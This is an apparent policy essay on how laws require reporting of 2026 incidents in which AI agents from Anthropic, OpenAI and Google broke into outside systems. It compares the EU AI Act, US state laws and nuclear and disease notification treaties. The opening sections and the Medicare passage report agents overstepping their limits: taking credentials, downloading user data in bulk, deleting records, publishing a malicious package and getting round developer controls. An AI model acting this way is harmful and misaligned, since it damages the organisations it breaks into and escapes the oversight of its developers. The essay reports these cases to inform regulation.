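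Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during tests that an outside firm, Irregular, had set up. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of these incidents to April. In the most serious case, a model took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In a later, fuller assessment, Anthropic added that this model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, one of them at a security company. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

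### Who learned what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Who found out | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face announces an intrusion and suspects an AI agent |
| 20 July | OpenAI | A day after a security alert, staff connect the intrusion to the company's own models |
| 21 July | Hugging Face and the public | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 24 July | Anthropic | A review prompted by OpenAI's news turns up three break-ins by Claude models |
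| 27 July | Two of the three organisations | Anthropic contacts all three but reaches only two |
| 30 July | The public | Anthropic publishes an account without naming the organisations |
| 3 August | Fifteen US states | Their attorneys general, citing the public record, ask OpenAI to keep its records on Hugging Face |
| 4 September | The public | Outside researchers publish the wiki episode; OpenAI confirms it the next day |
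| 7 September | AI Office, by this date | The European Commission confirms an incident report from OpenAI, by one account about the wiki |
| 11 September | The public | Outside researchers publish the RubyGems episode |
| 18 September | AI Office, by this date | The Commission says the office knows about RubyGems but has no formal report |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and had begun to contain it before OpenAI got in touch. It is less clear when OpenAI became aware. Its cybersecurity monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, but an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. If a legal deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, the law would have to specify whose awareness counts.

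Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after finding the break-ins, and the public three days after that. But by then the earliest break-in was about three months old, and neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything. Anthropic has since notified all the affected parties.

The public learned about the wiki and RubyGems incidents from outsiders. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before saying anything, and the company has acknowledged that it did not disclose the episode. Google similarly confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026).

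Anthropic's account also leaves out which countries the three organisations were in. This may be justified to protect the victims from publicity, but it means a government reading the account cannot tell whether it is an affected state. Data-breach law helps only a little. Under the GDPR, the organisation that held the personal data must normally notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, but this duty does not fall on the developer whose model took the data. If any of the three held data on Europeans, its 72 hours probably began when it received Anthropic's message.

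### The EU's duty to report

By July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted a duty to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, sets a reporting duty for companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category meant for the most powerful ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a provider must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on these models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities.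 The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025 and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The provider then has to decide whether an event was serious enough. DLA Piper (2025) sets out the definition in Article 3(49). An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
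- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague. Hacking is not on the list, and a break-in that exposes some data but damages nothing fits it poorly. The Commission's guidance says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the guidance is not binding.

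The phrase "without undue delay" sets no specific deadline, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show how they will comply. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the whole code. It connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own models on 20 July, so a five-day deadline counted from then would have fallen on 25 July. The code sets no obvious deadline for the wiki case, because the agents' behaviour was unintended but had no concrete consequence.

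The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which are AI products in sensitive uses that the law lists. Under Article 73, the provider of such a system must report a serious incident to a national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale are safe. The usual limit is fifteen days, with ten for a death and two for the most serious cases. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes the European Commission's draft guidance on this duty. The Commission said at the time that the duty would apply from August 2026.

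Under Article 73, a company reports an incident to the member state where it happened. If the law classed the imagined health assistant as high-risk, the company would report French overdoses in France and Irish ones in Ireland, and each country could investigate. For general-purpose models, Article 88 instead gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules. Member states don't have to argue over who leads, and a company deals with only one office, but enforcement depends on how well that office does its job. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information.

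OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but news outlets disagree about whether it also reported the wiki. The Next Web, relying on Reuters, wrote on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki and that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it arrived. Eleven days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. Both outlets refer to the same Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one of them may have misunderstood which incident the report concerned. If The Next Web is right, OpenAI reported an episode from the spring only around the time outsiders exposed it; if Euractiv is right, it never formally reported it.

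The RubyGems incident involves no such conflict. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading is possible because, by OpenAI's account, the agents did no harm that the definition covers.

### Do tests of unreleased models count?

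OpenAI's main agent in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that it never meant to release. The AI Act may not cover such a model at all, which is a harder problem than the definition of a serious incident.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, Küsters argues that the EU AI Act provided no clear channel for reporting the break-in to the AI Office. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market or into service, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. Küsters considers the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests of a model's abilities before they release it. He adds that everything the public knows about the incident depended on two companies' willingness to talk.

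Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The details of the incident give that conclusion some support. The unreleased model drove the main break-in, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. That part is hard to describe as testing before release. Article 2(8) also says that testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. The Commission could argue that the test became a real-world one when the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, though the Act uses that term for trials that a company sets up on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI planned this one.

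On the text alone, Küsters is probably right about an incident that involves only an unreleased model, and Bastians and Herbosch are probably right that this one involved more than that. Oddly, whether Europe's regulator hears about a break-in could depend on which of a company's models was running, even though this makes no difference to the organisation that was broken into.

Article 55 also does not specify whether the duty to report depends on the date of the incident or the date the company learned of it. This matters in the Claude cases because Anthropic ran the evaluations before release but discovered the break-ins only in July, after some of the models had gone into production. The tests would count as pre-release research under the first date, but under the second Anthropic was already the provider of a model on the market.

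Legislators left research out of the reporting rules because they did not want a laboratory to file paperwork every time an experiment went wrong. That is a strong argument when the failure stays in the laboratory, but a weak one when it reaches another company's database.

### The Commission starts asking questions

In October the AI Office requested information about the Hugging Face break-in and the three Claude cases, after finding the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a summit in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first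 reported the requests on 14 October. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers immediately questioned whether the Act reached that far.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission had also asked whether any organisations based in the EU were affected, which it was still trying to establish months after the companies gave their public accounts of the break-ins.

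The same sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, a theory that does not depend on the reporting duty. The Commission would then not have to argue about whether a break-in is a "serious incident". It would still have to address Article 2(8), which excludes research activity from the whole Act, not only from Article 55.

The requests do have one advantage over the French criminal inquiry into X, which depended on American help that never came. The AI Office wrote directly to the companies. It has no power to search an office in San Francisco, but OpenAI and Anthropic both sell to Europeans, and a bad answer can lead to a fine. This works only while a company wants to stay in the European market, so an American developer with no customers in the EU could ignore the letter.

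### California's threshold and the attorneys general

Fischer and Presta found no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report such a break-in. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without authority, and no person at OpenAI or Anthropic intended these intrusions. In September, the two companies and other developers signed a White House accord on controls and audits, but the existing reporting duties are in state law.

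California, where both companies are headquartered, passed the first of these laws, SB 53. A developer of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

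The reason is the law's definition. It covers loss of control over a model if that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The category closest to the Hugging Face incident is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but this counts only if it happens in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did get round its controls, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", so it was at least arguable that the incident met the definition. But no one had been hurt, and the law was plainly written with injuries in mind.

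New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will cut the deadline to 72 hours when they take effect at the start of 2027. They use essentially the same definition as California, so they would not have applied to these episodes either. Fischer and Presta judge that no break-in so far has clearly met that definition.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Position of the Hugging Face break-in |
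|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office | Without undue delay; five or fifteen days under the code of practice | OpenAI reported it; lawyers dispute whether it had to |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority | Usually fifteen days | Outside the regime, which covers high-risk systems |
| California SB 53 | State emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Below the threshold, according to state officials |
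| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | State authorities | 72 hours, from 2027 | Not yet in force; essentially the same definition as California |

The state attorneys general could act without any of these laws. On 3 August fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve all its records of the incident. According to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, they based the letter on facts that were already public and said that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. On 20 August Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents. In early September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, and on 30 September he served his own subpoena, which referred to "incidents" in the plural.

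The same state therefore had no right to a report about Hugging Face under its AI law, but it still demanded the documents under its general powers. A narrow reporting law may not matter much for an incident already in the news, since officials with strong investigative powers can ask for what they want. It matters far more for an incident that nobody has heard of. For example, Bonta could not have served a subpoena about the wiki in June, because that incident was not yet public.

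The letter and the subpoenas had different uses. A request to keep records takes an attorney general little effort and can go out within days, before anyone knows which law applies. It also guards against the routine deletion of logs. If the logs are gone, a later subpoena may produce very little. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, so deciding what to keep is not simple.

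### Other governments

Published accounts of the four episodes mention a formal report to only one authority outside the United States, the AI Office. The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests advanced models, itself reported a further incident from its testing of Claude Mythos 5.

OpenAI did notify another government about a fifth episode. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's personal information.

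Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response to the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. The company waited another 29 days, until 10 September, to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff found the email in a daily check almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, after a weekend. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI safety institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

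Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations, and that the agent might have compromised three other government systems. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, before completing its internal investigation.

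OpenAI caused most of the delay, but not all of it. A message about a foreign company's AI breaking into a national health system should not have taken nine days to reach the people responsible for cybersecurity. The AI Office at least gives developers an obvious place to report, whereas Australia had a general inbox. The Australian government now plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. If the International Law Commission's articles on transboundary harm applied, the United States would have been responsible for giving the warning. Some governments have begun to agree to share such alerts, but in this case the developer wrote to the agency directly.

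### What GovAI would change

GovAI's brief starts from how the public found out about these incidents. It learned from independent researchers, from the developers' and victims' own announcements and from government testers, and not from the reporting laws. Kara makes seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
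3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

Covering training and internal evaluation would achieve the most for the least effort, because it would settle the argument over Article 2(8) and remove the strange dependence on which model was running.

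The near-miss proposal is right in principle, since the wiki and RubyGems cases were the kind of warning a regulator should want. But it needs a sensible threshold. Dempsey cites a count of tens of thousands of incidents across the leading developers. When Anthropic widened its own search to about 481 million transcripts, an automated first scan flagged 9.2 million, and closer review found only the four cases Anthropic already knew about. A law that required a report on every odd transcript would overwhelm the AI Office. A narrower trigger, such as any unauthorised access to a system outside the company, would have covered the Hugging Face, Claude and Medicare cases. On the public facts, it might have missed the wiki case, depending on whether posting thousands of messages on an open site counts as unauthorised access.

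Independent investigations already happen, but developers choose whether to allow them and on what terms. OpenAI let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigate its models' behaviour and publish their own findings. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend. GovAI says such voluntary work on the Hugging Face incident produced concrete lessons, but that its limited scope left important questions open.

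Legal protection for early reports is the hardest recommendation to reconcile with what the American states did. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within two weeks of its disclosure, and two of them later issued subpoenas. Another developer might respond by disclosing less about its own incidents. But overly generous protection could let a company escape liability for real harm just by filing a report. GovAI suggests a pilot, which seems sensible given that risk.

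Better reporting also cannot help if the developer does not notice what its agents have done. OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents on the wiki, as did everyone else's until outside researchers went looking. More reliable tracing of agents would let victims and researchers identify the developer without waiting for it to come forward. Hugging Face waited five days after its announcement for OpenAI to confirm whose agents had broken in.

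Kara's brief covers the laws of American states and the EU, and its recommendations would improve the information those authorities receive. None of the seven recommendations would require a developer to tell a foreign government that the developer's agents had entered its systems. Under a reformed SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare break-in promptly to California, but could still have notified the Australian government by email.

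## Nuclear accidents: telling other countries, and naming one court

Governments have a treaty on whom to warn when an accident in one country may harm people in another, but it covers only nuclear accidents. They wrote it in 1986, after the Soviet Union took almost three days to acknowledge the explosion at the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine. Older treaties determine which country's courts hear the victims' claims.

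### How Sweden found out about Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident began at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986, according to Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident*, a law article on Soviet responsibility for the fallout. The first foreign alarm came on Monday from Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant. *Chernobyl* (1986), by the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection, describes that day almost hour by hour.

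At around 10 a.m. the radiation monitors at Forsmark's gate went off as workers left, because the workers had picked up radioactive dust while crossing open ground. Radiation levels inside the reactor buildings were normal, but managers declared an alert and evacuated non-essential staff. Then a research centre about 200 km down the coast reported abnormal radiation, as did Finland and Denmark, so a leak at Forsmark was no longer a likely explanation.

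Sweden's defence research institute ran a network of sensitive air samplers, built to check whether countries were obeying nuclear test bans. The mix of radioactive substances in a filter from Stockholm showed that a reactor had had an accident. Weather data showed that the air had come from the Baltic republics, Belarus and Ukraine, which ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. The radiation protection authorities had this result by about 1 p.m., three hours after the first alarm.

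According to the Kyiv Post, Sweden's embassy in Moscow told the Soviet authorities that a severe accident had probably happened in the south-west of their country, and they denied it. Time reported that the denials lasted six hours. At 9 p.m., more than 67 hours after the explosion, a Moscow newsreader read a four-sentence statement acknowledging that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl. It gave no radiation figures. A White House spokesman told reporters that day that the United States had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels either (UPI 1986).

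The first contaminated air had reached Sweden on Sunday 27 April. Some of the institute's permanent measuring stations registered a rise that day, but staff began collecting the data systematically only on Monday morning. A call from Moscow on Saturday would have given Sweden time to prepare before the cloud arrived. Radioactive iodine passes from grass to cows to milk, so Swedish authorities had farmers in the contaminated areas keep their dairy cows indoors, which works best if done before the cows eat the contaminated grass.

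### What the 1986 convention requires

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, responded quickly to the Chernobyl explosion. IAEA's *Measures to strengthen international co-operation in nuclear safety and radiological protection* (1986) traces the draft of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) to a decision of its board on 21 May. A special session of member states adopted the convention on 26 September, five months after the explosion. According to the IAEA record, one delegate at that session said that the early delay had caused difficulties for governments, though he acknowledged that Soviet experts had given a full account of the accident in August.

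Article 1 covers accidents involving a listed kind of facility or activity under a member state's jurisdiction or control. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to, and the release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The list includes any nuclear reactor, fuel and waste plants, transport, and radioactive sources in medicine and industry, but does not mention nuclear weapons. For accidents outside the list, Article 3 provides only that states "may" notify.

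Under Article 2, the state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that are or may be affected what happened, when, and where. It can notify those countries directly or through the IAEA, which must pass the warning on. The convention does not define "forthwith" as a number of hours. The duty falls on the state, not the company that runs the plant, so the government must first learn of the accident from the operator.

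The state must then send the further information listed in Article 5, including the assumed or established cause, the amount and make-up of the release, the weather, monitoring results, and the protective measures taken or planned. It only has to send what it has at the time, but it must send updates. This is sensible in an emergency because a government cannot delay its warning on the grounds that it is still investigating. OpenAI's late warning to Australia about Medicare followed that kind of delay.

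Article 7 may be the most useful provision. It requires each member to name a contact point that is available around the clock, and the IAEA keeps the list. A warning should therefore not sit for a day and a half in an inbox meant for something else.

The convention has no penalties. Under Article 11, members that disagree about what it means or how it applies must consult each other. If they haven't settled the dispute after a year, either side can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins. Under the convention, the IAEA receives and passes on information but has no power to inspect the site of a suspected accident.

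### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

The convention had a difficult test in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission that does not occur in nature. Doctors use small amounts of it to treat eye tumours. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) compiles about 1,100 air measurements and 200 fallout measurements. The highest reading in the IAEA's own collection, from Bucharest on 30 September, was 145 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air. That is roughly one radioactive decay every seven seconds in each cubic metre, far too little to hurt anyone.

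No country had announced an accident, so scientists had to work out the source from the cloud. A damaged reactor releases many radioactive substances at once, but this cloud contained almost none except ruthenium. The IAEA checked whether a satellite with a ruthenium power source had burned up in the atmosphere and found that none had. A medical source would have been far too small. That left a plant that handles spent nuclear fuel.

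Researchers then looked for the source by combining the air readings with weather records and calculating which release points, dates and quantities would produce the pattern the stations had measured. Stations that detected nothing also helped, because they ruled out places from which the wind would have carried the cloud to them. France's radiation protection institute, IRSN, used 368 results from 28 countries. It concluded that the release took place in the last week of September, somewhere between the Volga and the Urals, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. IRSN's German counterpart largely agreed, but could not exclude other parts of southern Russia.

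Later work narrowed the area. Van Leuven, De Meutter and colleagues (2025), in *Source reconstruction via deposition measurements of an undeclared radiological atmospheric release*, list seven earlier reconstructions. Five name Mayak, a nuclear complex in the southern Urals that reprocesses spent fuel, and the other two give an area around it. The studies disagree much more about the size of the release, with estimates from 130 to 1,100 terabecquerels. (A terabecquerel is a trillion decays per second.)

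The cloud's chemistry provided independent evidence. It also held traces of ruthenium-103, which decays much faster than ruthenium-106, and the ratio between them suggested that the fuel had left its reactor only about two years earlier. Reprocessing plants normally wait about three. One theory is that Mayak was using unusually fresh fuel to make a strong radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, found that stable ruthenium on an air filter from Vienna matched spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor. Mayak routinely reprocesses such fuel. The match also made a link to weapons production unlikely.

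### Russia's denial

Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company that owns Mayak, denied any incident at its sites in September or October, and Russian authorities cited that denial when the IAEA asked. Russia's nuclear regulator reported on 22 November that it had found no breaches at Mayak, according to TASS's *Russian watchdog finds no excess radiation levels at nuclear facility in Urals*.

Rosatom gave its fullest defence in 2019, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. It argued that a release of 250 terabecquerels would have set off alarms at the plant, and that monitors there would have recorded levels thousands of times higher than they did. It also said an independent laboratory had tested 250 employees and found no excess exposure. Russian officials had earlier pointed out that Romania's readings were higher than Russia's. Masson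 and colleagues took the Romanian readings into account and still excluded a source in Romania.

The argument about the alarms is reasonable, and measurements on the site could have tested it. The Russian weather service had measured ruthenium at 986 times the previous month's level at one post within 100 km of Mayak, and at 440 times at another. It insisted that it had concealed nothing, because the figures had been on its website since 13 October. But the IAEA's collection held only two Russian readings, from Yekaterinburg and St Petersburg. One showed no ruthenium and the other very little.

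Russia set up an international commission, which met in Moscow in January and April 2018. IRSN's *Detection in October 2017 of Ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2018) reports that the commission's members agreed at the first meeting that the release was large and that neither a medical source nor a satellite could explain it. They did not agree on where it happened. *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, a statement by ENSREG, the European regulators' joint group, says that the regulators formally asked about taking measurements on site and got no positive answer. The commission ended without a joint conclusion on the source. In August 2025, Van Leuven and colleagues wrote that no one had yet officially declared a release.

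### Why nobody could compel an answer

Russia could have admitted a leak and still argued that it had no duty to report it. The convention required a report only if the release could matter for another state's radiological safety, and the French, German and IAEA experts all found that the levels abroad were harmless. The better reading is probably that a state must judge the danger when the release happens, before it knows where the wind will carry it. Masson's group described a "massive" release, and a government that knew of one that large should not have waited to see who was downwind. But the convention's wording does not settle the question. Incidents involving AI agents raise the same difficulty, as when California's officials decided that the break-in at Hugging Face fell below their reporting threshold.

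Article 6 requires a state to respond promptly to an affected country's questions, "as far as is reasonably practicable", but only if that state is already providing information under the convention. A state that never notified anyone does not owe answers under that article, so it has fewer obligations than one that gave an honest early warning.

The IAEA could only ask countries for information. In the region, 36 countries sent measurements, and they and nine others without monitoring equipment denied that anything on their territory had caused the rise. The agency then announced that it could not locate the release "without factual reporting from a State of the origin". Under the Lotus rule, other governments could not send inspectors to the Urals without Russia's consent. They would have had to wait a year to bring a case before an international court, and could have done so only if Russia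 had not opted out. The judges would have needed the same evidence from Mayak that the regulators had failed to get.

### What detection can replace

In both cases other countries learned of the release from their own instruments. In 1986 Sweden had a short list of possible sites within three hours, and in 2017 IRSN had identified a probable region within weeks. Detection also gave governments grounds to ask questions, which may have hastened the announcement about Chernobyl.

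This works only because countries pay for monitoring in ordinary times. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* (Jakab, Ádámné Sió and colleagues, 2019) describes a legal duty on Hungarian power plants, research centres and public bodies to sample air, water and food routinely. European laboratories also share trace readings through an informal network called the Ring of Five. When monitors found ruthenium and caesium again in June 2020, in a separate event, 37 states volunteered information within days, according to the IAEA's *Ruthenium and Cesium detections in Europe* (2020). Affected states share readily because they have little to hide, but the source state, which knows the most, has the strongest reason to keep quiet.

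Detecting the ruthenium was enough to identify a probable plant but not to establish what went wrong there, so operators of other reprocessing plants could not learn much from the accident.

AI incidents leave less evidence than nuclear accidents. Ruthenium drifts across borders whether or not anyone announces the release, and its isotopes give clues about the fuel they came from. An AI agent that breaks into a company may leave only some log entries on that company's servers, and those entries may not identify the developer. The outside researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki did roughly what the Swedish laboratory did, but they had no permanent monitoring network to rely on.

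### One operator and one court

Separate treaties govern who pays after a nuclear accident. The main ones are the 1960 Paris Convention and the 1963 Vienna Convention. A 1988 protocol links the two, and the 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation adds an international fund. The *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026) from WNTI, which represents the nuclear transport industry, describes the treaties' purpose as harmonising national laws and settling which court has jurisdiction and which law applies when damage crosses a border.

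The treaties do this with two rules. First, only the operator of the installation is liable, so victims do not sue the firm that designed the reactor or supplied a faulty valve. Second, normally only the courts of the state where the accident happened may hear claims. A UK government (2026) memorandum describes these rules as "channelling" liability to the operator and jurisdiction to that state's courts.

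The imagined health assistant's victims might sue in any of thirty countries under thirty sets of rules, whereas in the nuclear system a farmer in one country and a hotel owner in another go to the same court, which hears the evidence once. The operator and its assets are usually in the court's country, so the court can enforce its own judgment. One court can also divide limited money among all the victims. With thirty courts, claimants in the country with the fastest court might take all the operator's money before the others had a hearing.

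Under the *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, the state where the installation stands must make sure that at least 300 million special drawing rights (SDRs) are available. An SDR is a unit of the International Monetary Fund worth a little more than a dollar. The convention requires an equitable distribution of this first sum "without discrimination on the basis of nationality, domicile or residence". If damage exceeds that sum, the member states contribute to a shared fund according to a formula. The shared fund can go further and favour victims abroad. Where the national limit is below 600 million SDRs, half of the fund is for victims anywhere and the other half only for those outside the accident state, according to a UK government (2025) summary.

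### The price of the bargain

Victims give up a good deal in return. These treaties let states cap what the operator owes, the shared fund adds only a limited amount, and victims bear any remaining loss. Some European states have promised more under the *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention* on nuclear liability, which raises the total to €1.5 billion for Paris members that join it. Even that would cover only a small part of the losses from an accident on the scale of Chernobyl. Caps have a real justification, though, because operators and insurers can plan for a known sum, and a small certain fund may be worth more to victims than a large claim against a bankrupt company.

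They also have to trust a foreign court. Its judges may sympathise with a national company that employs thousands of people, and in some countries the state owns the operator. If the ruthenium cloud had ruined crops in Romania and these rules had applied, the farmers would have had to sue in Russia, where the regulator had already found nothing wrong. The ban on discrimination governs how a court shares out money, so it is not much help to a claimant who cannot convince the court that there was an accident.

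The largest gap is that the rules bind only the states that join. The Soviet Union had joined neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention in 1986, so Sweden had no designated court in which to claim for its losses and no fund to compensate them. In Sweden's most contaminated areas, a large share of slaughtered reindeer held more than 10,000 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, over thirty times the permitted level. Reindeer were the main livelihood of the Sami herders there.

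That left general international law, including the duty to prevent serious harm across borders. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* reported that lawyers saw crucial differences between Chernobyl and precedents such as the Trail smelter and a Soviet satellite that had scattered debris over Canada. They considered compensation unlikely, although some thought Moscow might pay to improve its image.

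A country can let victims of a nuclear accident abroad sue in its own courts. Swiss law, for example, allows this in the canton where they suffered the damage if the Paris Convention does not cover the accident. But enforcing a Swiss judgment against a foreign operator with no property in Switzerland would depend on another country's help.

Membership is still growing slowly. The supplementary convention took effect for the United Kingdom only on 1 January 2026, according to the UK government's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)* (2026). A proposed amendment to the funding formula would remove an obligation on states without reactors, which should make it easier for them to join. These states have a reason to join, because the treaty allows the country where an accident happens to exclude damage in non-member countries from its national compensation.

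Copying the one-court rule for AI would need some new definitions. A power station has an address and a known operator, but lawyers could place the health assistant's accident in either the United States or Ireland. The rule would also have to specify one liable company. In Tran's example of the medical chatbot, making the Southeast Asian firm solely liable would give patients a court they could reach but perhaps very little money. Making the American developer solely liable would perhaps give them access to more money, but in a court they would struggle to reach.

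## Disease outbreaks: why governments report late

Governments agreed to warn each other about disease long before they agreed to do so for radiation. Their current rules, the International Health Regulations, grew out of nineteenth-century efforts to control cholera and quarantine. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, administers the Regulations, which bind 197 states. They cover nearly the whole world because they bind every WHO member that does not object before a deadline, whereas a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it (South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, 2025).

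During an outbreak, other countries depend on one government for information, as Sweden did after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The state where the disease appears controls the hospitals, the laboratories and the patients' records. WHO can offer to send investigators, but they cannot enter without that state's consent.

### The steps in the Regulations

The process starts in a clinic or a village. Each country must be able to notice an unusual number of illnesses or deaths there and pass the information up. National officials must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, using four questions from an annex to the Regulations:

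1. Is the event's impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A government that answers yes to two of the questions must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A similar trigger could also suit AI incidents. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, governments must report even one case without going through the questions. All notices go through a national focal point, an office that must be reachable at all times.

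The questions do not require a diagnosis, so a government may have to report a disease that nobody has identified. Under the fourth question, the likelihood that other countries will close their borders counts as a reason to report, although it is also a government's main reason to keep quiet.

These deadlines cover only about three days at the end of the process. Before that, local and regional officials must promptly pass on what they know, but no rule can make them report an outbreak they have mistaken for malaria.

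Under Article 9, WHO may use news stories, doctors' emails, warnings from neighbouring countries and other reports without waiting for the government concerned to come forward. It must then ask that government to verify the report, and the government has 24 hours to reply with whatever information it has. WHO also offers to help investigate. If the government declines, WHO "should" tell other countries what it knows when the risk is large enough. The nuclear convention has no equivalent, so governments had no deadline to answer when the IAEA asked about ruthenium in 2017.

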